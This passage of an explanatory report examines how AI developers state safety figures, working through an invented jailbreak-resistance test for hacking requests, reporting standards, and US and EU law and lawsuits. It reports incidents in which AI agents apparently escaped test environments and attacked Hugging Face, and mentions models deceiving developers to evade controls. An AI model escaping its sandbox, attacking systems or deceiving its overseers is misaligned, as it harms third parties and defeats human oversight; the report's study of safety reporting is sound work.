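5. Add an interval. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 500), or 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 26%. It applies to similar tasks and similar attackers, not to a method that somebody invents next year.
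6. Add baselines. The same testers succeed on 410 tasks with the safeguards off and on 150 against the company's previous version.
7. Name the version. The company tested model 4.2 with version 7 of its filter, in its own app. Customers who connect to the model directly don't get the filter.
8. List the results it had left out. Attackers writing in languages other than English succeeded on 62 of 200 tasks, or 31%. The safeguards also refused 30 of 1,000 harmless requests. The company had abandoned one run because of a software fault.
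9. Say who checked. An outside firm repeated the test with 200 new tasks and its own attackers, who succeeded on 54, or 27%. That result has an interval of 21% to 33%, so it is consistent with the company's own.

In the baseline with safeguards off, the testers still failed on 90 tasks, presumably because the model wasn't able to help, so the company shouldn't count those attacks as blocked by its safeguards. If the testers succeeded with safeguards off on every task where they succeeded with them on, the safeguards stopped 300 of the 410 attacks that would otherwise have worked, or 73%.

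The finished statement could read:

> In March 2026, experienced attackers who knew how our safeguards work tried to get prohibited hacking help from our app (model 4.2, filter 7). With up to 100 attempts per task, they succeeded on 110 of 500 tasks (22%, 95% interval 18–26%). They succeeded on 410 with the safeguards off and on 150 against our previous version. We counted a success if two specialists agreed that the answer contained usable instructions. We drew the tasks at random, 100 from each of five categories, from 2,000 written by outsiders. In a separate test in languages other than English, attackers succeeded on 62 of 200 tasks (31%). The safeguards blocked 30 of 1,000 harmless requests. We abandoned one run because of a software fault. These results do not cover customers who connect to the model directly. We paid an outside firm, which could publish without our approval, to repeat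 the main test on 200 new tasks. Its attackers succeeded on 54 (27%).

Few customers will read all of that, so the company also needs a headline that is accurate on its own. One possibility is "Skilled attackers with 100 tries got past our safeguards on 22% of hacking tasks, down from 30%." The eight-point fall has a margin of error of about five points, so it is probably real.

The company could lose sales by being honest. If a rival with identical safeguards kept advertising "up to 99%", many buyers would think the rival's product was safer.

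### What the company could keep secret

The company has no good reason to hide the definition of a failure, the counts, the number of attempts, the version or the name of the firm that checked the figure. Other details could help an attacker. ISED suggests deciding separately what to share with the public, with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and with the system's developer. For example, someone who finds a new jailbreak could give the method to the developer and an institute, but give the public only a general description of the test.

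The company's claim should then depend on whether anyone outside has seen the missing material:

| Kept from the public | If an outside reviewer has seen it | If nobody outside has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 tasks | Keep the figures and print the reviewer's opinion of the tasks. | Say that no outsider has examined the tasks. |
| The attacks that worked | Keep "experienced attackers" if the reviewer agrees that the methods were good. | Say "attackers we hired". |
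| What the attackers knew about the safeguards | Keep "who knew how our safeguards work" if the reviewer confirms it. | Say "whom we briefed". |
| The results of other tests | Print the reviewer's statement on whether any were much worse. | Say "in one of our tests" and draw no conclusion about hacking in general. |

If the company can't show any of this to a reviewer, it can claim only that attackers succeeded on 22% of tasks in an internal test that no outsider has examined. That is still worth publishing because it shows a substantial failure rate. But under the Oxford rule, the company couldn't use it to argue that the product is safe enough to sell.

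### Objections to the standards

A complete report can still describe a bad test. STREAM acknowledges that a report can meet its standard even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed", and warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. If the outside specialists in the invented example had written 500 tasks that no criminal would bother with, every number in the statement would still be correct, but the test would reveal little about real attacks.

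Full reporting at least gives experts a chance to spot problems. Outsiders could tell that o3's flat virology score might be misleading only because OpenAI had named the version of the test it used. But someone has to do the checking, and the survey found that a second party had reported a result for fewer than 2% of model-benchmark pairs.

Developers can also game a checklist. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as asking whether anyone independent reviewed a test's answer key instead of how the developer built the test. But a developer can still earn full credit on some criteria by explaining why it didn't do something, such as compare its AI grader with human experts. That is reasonable in a reporting standard, but it means a company could score well after doing few of the checks. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and STREAM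 acknowledges that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one.

The score could become a best-case figure too. If a company announced that "our report meets 26 of 28 criteria", many readers would take this as a statement about safety, although it only describes the report. *Evaluation Cards* avoids this problem by giving no grades or pass marks. Under the Oxford proposal, the most likely abuse is calling evidence too dangerous to share when it is only embarrassing. Reviewers could therefore reject the authors' choice of tier, and papers could be rejected if their authors claimed secrecy in bad faith. ISED adds that very rigid templates can encourage gaming, which is a reason to revise them regularly.

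The most serious objection is that disclosure can help attackers. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper about sexual abuse images of children, points out that if developers publish which safeguards their models have, offenders can look for the models that have none. Similarly, attackers could learn from the invented statement that they may do better in a language other than English. They could discover this by trying a few languages, but the company would be saving them the effort. The company could instead write that attackers succeeded on 31% of tasks "in one setting that we are still fixing", show the details to a reviewer, and name the setting after fixing it. Customers would still know that the product has a weakness and how large it is.

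Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI company transparency, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Publishing one sample question does little damage, as Reed and colleagues point out, and is enough to show a reader what kind of test it was. ISED recommends keeping some questions private and comparing a model's scores on the private and published ones. If the model does much better on the published questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the published ones. ISED thinks testers would have to keep a large proportion private, because a developer can use even a partial set to generate similar questions for training.

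An outside body can also keep all the test questions private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST, a US agency, is starting a voluntary programme that will test submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. The first phase will take a limited number of outside models, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because it has few datasets and tasks so far.

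## What the law requires and what it punishes

None of these reporting standards is law, so a developer can ignore them without penalty. Consumer-protection law penalises companies that mislead their customers, but mostly lets them withhold information. Disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, require the developers of the most powerful models to report certain information. A reader who wants to check a safety figure needs to know whether any of these laws could make the developer reveal the baseline, the results it left out or the conditions of the test.

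### Evidence before the claim

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that could affect what they buy or do. The company doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone, and the claim doesn't have to be false. A true best-case figure can therefore be deceptive, for example if the company leaves out a fact that customers need to understand it.

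Companies must also have adequate evidence for a claim, known as substantiation, before they make it. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that. In other cases, the FTC considers factors including how much harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting better evidence and how much evidence experts in the field would expect.

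The FTC applied these rules to an AI accuracy percentage in 2025. Workado, a small company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing in independent testing. Workado had told customers that the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively.

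Workado settled, so no court tested these allegations. Under the August 2025 final order, it can advertise the accuracy of such a tool only if the claim isn't misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence. It also had to email customers about the case. It paid no fine, which is common for a first offence under Section 5, but a company that breaks an FTC order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

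The same reasoning would apply to the invented company that advertised safeguards blocking "up to 99% of attacks". The FTC's lawyers would first ask what customers understood by the claim. As with the window advertisements, many customers would probably expect to get the maximum. The lawyers would then ask what evidence the company had on the day it published the claim. Its 99% came from the best category and a single attempt per task, which doesn't show that the safeguards would stop 99% of attacks by someone who can adapt and try again. A good result from a better test run later wouldn't justify the original claim.

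Vague claims are harder to challenge. Courts usually treat a boast that nobody can measure, such as "our most responsible model yet", as puffery that no reasonable customer would rely on. Google's claim about its "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" falls between puffery and a measurable claim, because Google could at least count its evaluations. A company could also argue that a figure deep in a system card is meant to inform researchers, not to sell anything. That argument would be much weaker for a figure in a launch post.

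The FTC can demand the baseline, the omitted results and the full test records. But it generally has to keep this material confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless the agency brings a case. Workado's customers learned of the 53% figure because the FTC published its complaint.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

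The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on October 14. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Its lawyers could use the marketing materials to compare what a company told customers about safety with what the company's internal records showed at the time.

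On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but gave no details, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government.

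None of this shows that either company deceived anyone. The FTC can investigate unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so the case might concern weak security rather than misleading claims. It might also end without the agency publishing its findings.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety* (Nagle, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated. Florida had sued in June. California sued on November 16, mainly over a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

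The states object to several kinds of safety statement. The table gives their allegations, which no court has yet upheld.

| State | What OpenAI allegedly led people to believe | What the state alleges was true |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | ChatGPT was safe, and suitable for teenagers. | OpenAI knew that it had serious risks, such as encouraging self-harm and feeding delusions. |
| The eight states, as the Associated Press summarises their suits | ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. | OpenAI undermined safety in pursuit of profit. |
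| Florida | ChatGPT was safe. | OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings. |
| California | OpenAI monitored its experimental models robustly and tested them in secure environments. | OpenAI broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. |

The Arkansas allegations come from *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026), and the Associated Press summary comes from *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). Florida set out its case in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General). The states differ in how much weight they put on OpenAI's statements. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition accuses the company of failing to give proper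 warnings or restrict how people, particularly minors, use the chatbot.

OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to its protections for young users, which include reminders to take breaks and safeguards meant to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. On the escaped agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing its models' behaviour and had found nothing close to the July incident. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense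 Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

The statements in the table are general assurances, not percentages. To show that testing was not "adequate" or that monitoring was not "robust", a state has to persuade a court of what a reasonable customer would take those words to mean. A number would be easier to test, since a court could compare it with the company's records.

California disputes a figure that OpenAI disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts cover the same period and use the same definition, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of the incidents. But OpenAI may have found more incidents after it published its count,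 or the investigators may have used a broader definition. Settling this requires knowing the dates and what OpenAI counted as losing control.

Another statement about the July incident shows why scope matters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily think that no customer data was involved.

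State investigators can demand records, though they don't always get them. California's Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders that describe some of the incidents in general terms. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment but reported no reply. Now that the state has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, and some of that evidence may become public at trial. This could take years, and judges can seal trade secrets.

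The size of the penalties could depend heavily on how courts count violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, and twice as much where the victim was elderly or had a disability. The basic penalty in Arkansas would be $500 million if the court counted one violation for each of 50,000 misled users, but the total might be less than OpenAI's legal fees if it counted one for each misleading statement.

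Some of the court orders the states want would affect future claims more directly. Arkansas wants to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Florida wants to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An order like Florida's could prevent misleading statements, but OpenAI could comply without publishing any test results.

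### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new model or substantially change an existing one, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card.

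The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. Most of the safety figures that ordinary users care about fall outside this definition. For example, it doesn't cover OpenAI's 65–80% reduction in poor responses to people in distress, because harm to many users in separate conversations isn't a single incident.

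Even for catastrophic risks, the law requires only a summary. A developer could write that it ran eight biology evaluations, that an outside firm helped with two, and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include the previous model's scores, the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were on. But a developer that promises such details in its own framework can be fined for not following it, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less.

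SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. In principle, this covers a true figure that gives a false impression. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that deliberately hid a much worse result would find it hard to use that exception, but one that compared its model with an easy baseline and never considered another might well succeed.

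Developers may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. Such reports may be the most likely way for regulators to learn of an omitted result, since outsiders rarely know it exists.

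Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording, which it had written itself, ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

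California's AI law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When California sued over the attack, the title page of its complaint cited the state's general unfair-competition law and its public-nuisance law, not SB 53.

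### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

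Like California's law, the RAISE Act is more likely to make developers describe their safety process than give the details behind a percentage. The main difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will assess large developers and publish annual reports. If its staff ask for the evidence behind developers' summaries, they could find a weak baseline or a missing result that the summaries don't show.

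### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU asks for far more detail, but most of it goes to regulators. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began in August 2026.

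A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer must send the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market, though it can sometimes take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report. It must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the report must cover:

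- how the developer ran and scored the test, and what it did to draw out the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and across versions of the model and test settings
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, with more if the AI Office asks.

This would reveal much of what is missing from a typical safety figure. The comparison across versions could expose a developer that had compared its new model only with an unusually bad predecessor. The requirement for random samples stops the developer from sending only transcripts that make the model look good. The report may still omit results, because the developer initially decides which evaluations are relevant, and an abandoned run might never appear.

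Developers must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another that has already been through the process. A developer is also exempt if it searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't find any. If no outsiders took part, the developer must explain why in the report.

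The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers publish a summary only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. Someone checking a percentage in a launch post therefore can't use the code to demand the baseline, even when the AI Office has it.

Besides reading the developer's report, the Commission can request documents and get access to a model to test it, either itself or through independent experts. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is a much stronger reason to give complete answers than California's $1 million.

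### The White House accord and an industry standards body

Leaders of large technology companies signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, one day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Such an accord gives outsiders no right to demand test records. It could still have some legal force through consumer-protection law, because the FTC has often treated a company's broken public promises, especially about privacy, as deception. That works only if the promise is specific. "We will publish the previous model's score next to the new one" would be easy to enforce, unlike "we will test our models responsibly."

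President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-chairs, also announced an industry-wide mandate in October that requires companies to immediately give notice of safety incidents and fix the problems, according to Curi. These notices could reveal failures that a company would rather not mention, but they wouldn't show how it calculated a refusal rate.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a standards body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA has power over its members because most brokerages that deal with the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body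 that companies could leave at will would be closer to MITRE's evaluations, which Microsoft and others abandoned.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators could see baselines, failed runs and test settings. How much of this the public learned would depend on what the evaluators could publish, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought to control.

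Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change how companies behave. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails a check, and a requirement to fix the problem. Of these, common standards would help most with safety figures, because two companies could no longer use the same words for different tests. The standards body is still only planned.

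### Could liability make developers say less?

Workado can comply with its order by never advertising an accuracy figure again. Pieces Technologies, whose settlement requires it to explain any metric it advertises, could also stop advertising metrics. Their customers would no longer see a misleading number, but they would not learn any more about how often the products fail.

If the law punishes misleading statements but permits silence, a lawyer may reasonably advise an AI developer to publish less. A system card with 200 results gives a state attorney general 200 statements to examine, and the developer's warnings about its own models can become evidence that it knew of a danger. Precise claims add to the risk because they are easier to test. A rival or regulator can check a developer's report that attackers succeeded on 22% of tasks, but a developer that refers to "robust safeguards" can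 defend itself by arguing over what "robust" means.

Recent events give this argument some support. The first two companies to receive the FTC's demands had both publicly reported incidents with their agents, and Arkansas cites such incidents in its complaint against OpenAI. But the incidents were serious, so it's hard to tell whether regulators chose these companies because they disclosed the incidents or because of the incidents themselves.

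Concealment also carries legal risks. California's comparison of 27 public incidents with an unpublished figure of more than 80 is damaging because it suggests that OpenAI withheld information. If OpenAI had published the larger number, the state could still have sued over the escapes, but not over the difference between the two numbers. Large customers can also refuse to buy from a developer that won't answer questions about its tests, though someone using a free chatbot doesn't have that leverage.

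Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to stay silent by making disclosure compulsory and protecting honest mistakes. SB 53 does some of both. Its good-faith exception protects a developer from penalties if a careful estimate turns out to be wrong, but it may also excuse a careless choice of baseline. The EU's confidential reports reduce the risk that a candid admission will end up in a lawsuit, but they keep most of the evidence from the public. Either approach needs a regulator that will collect fines. For years, the US government failed to collect them from drug companies that didn't post their trial results.
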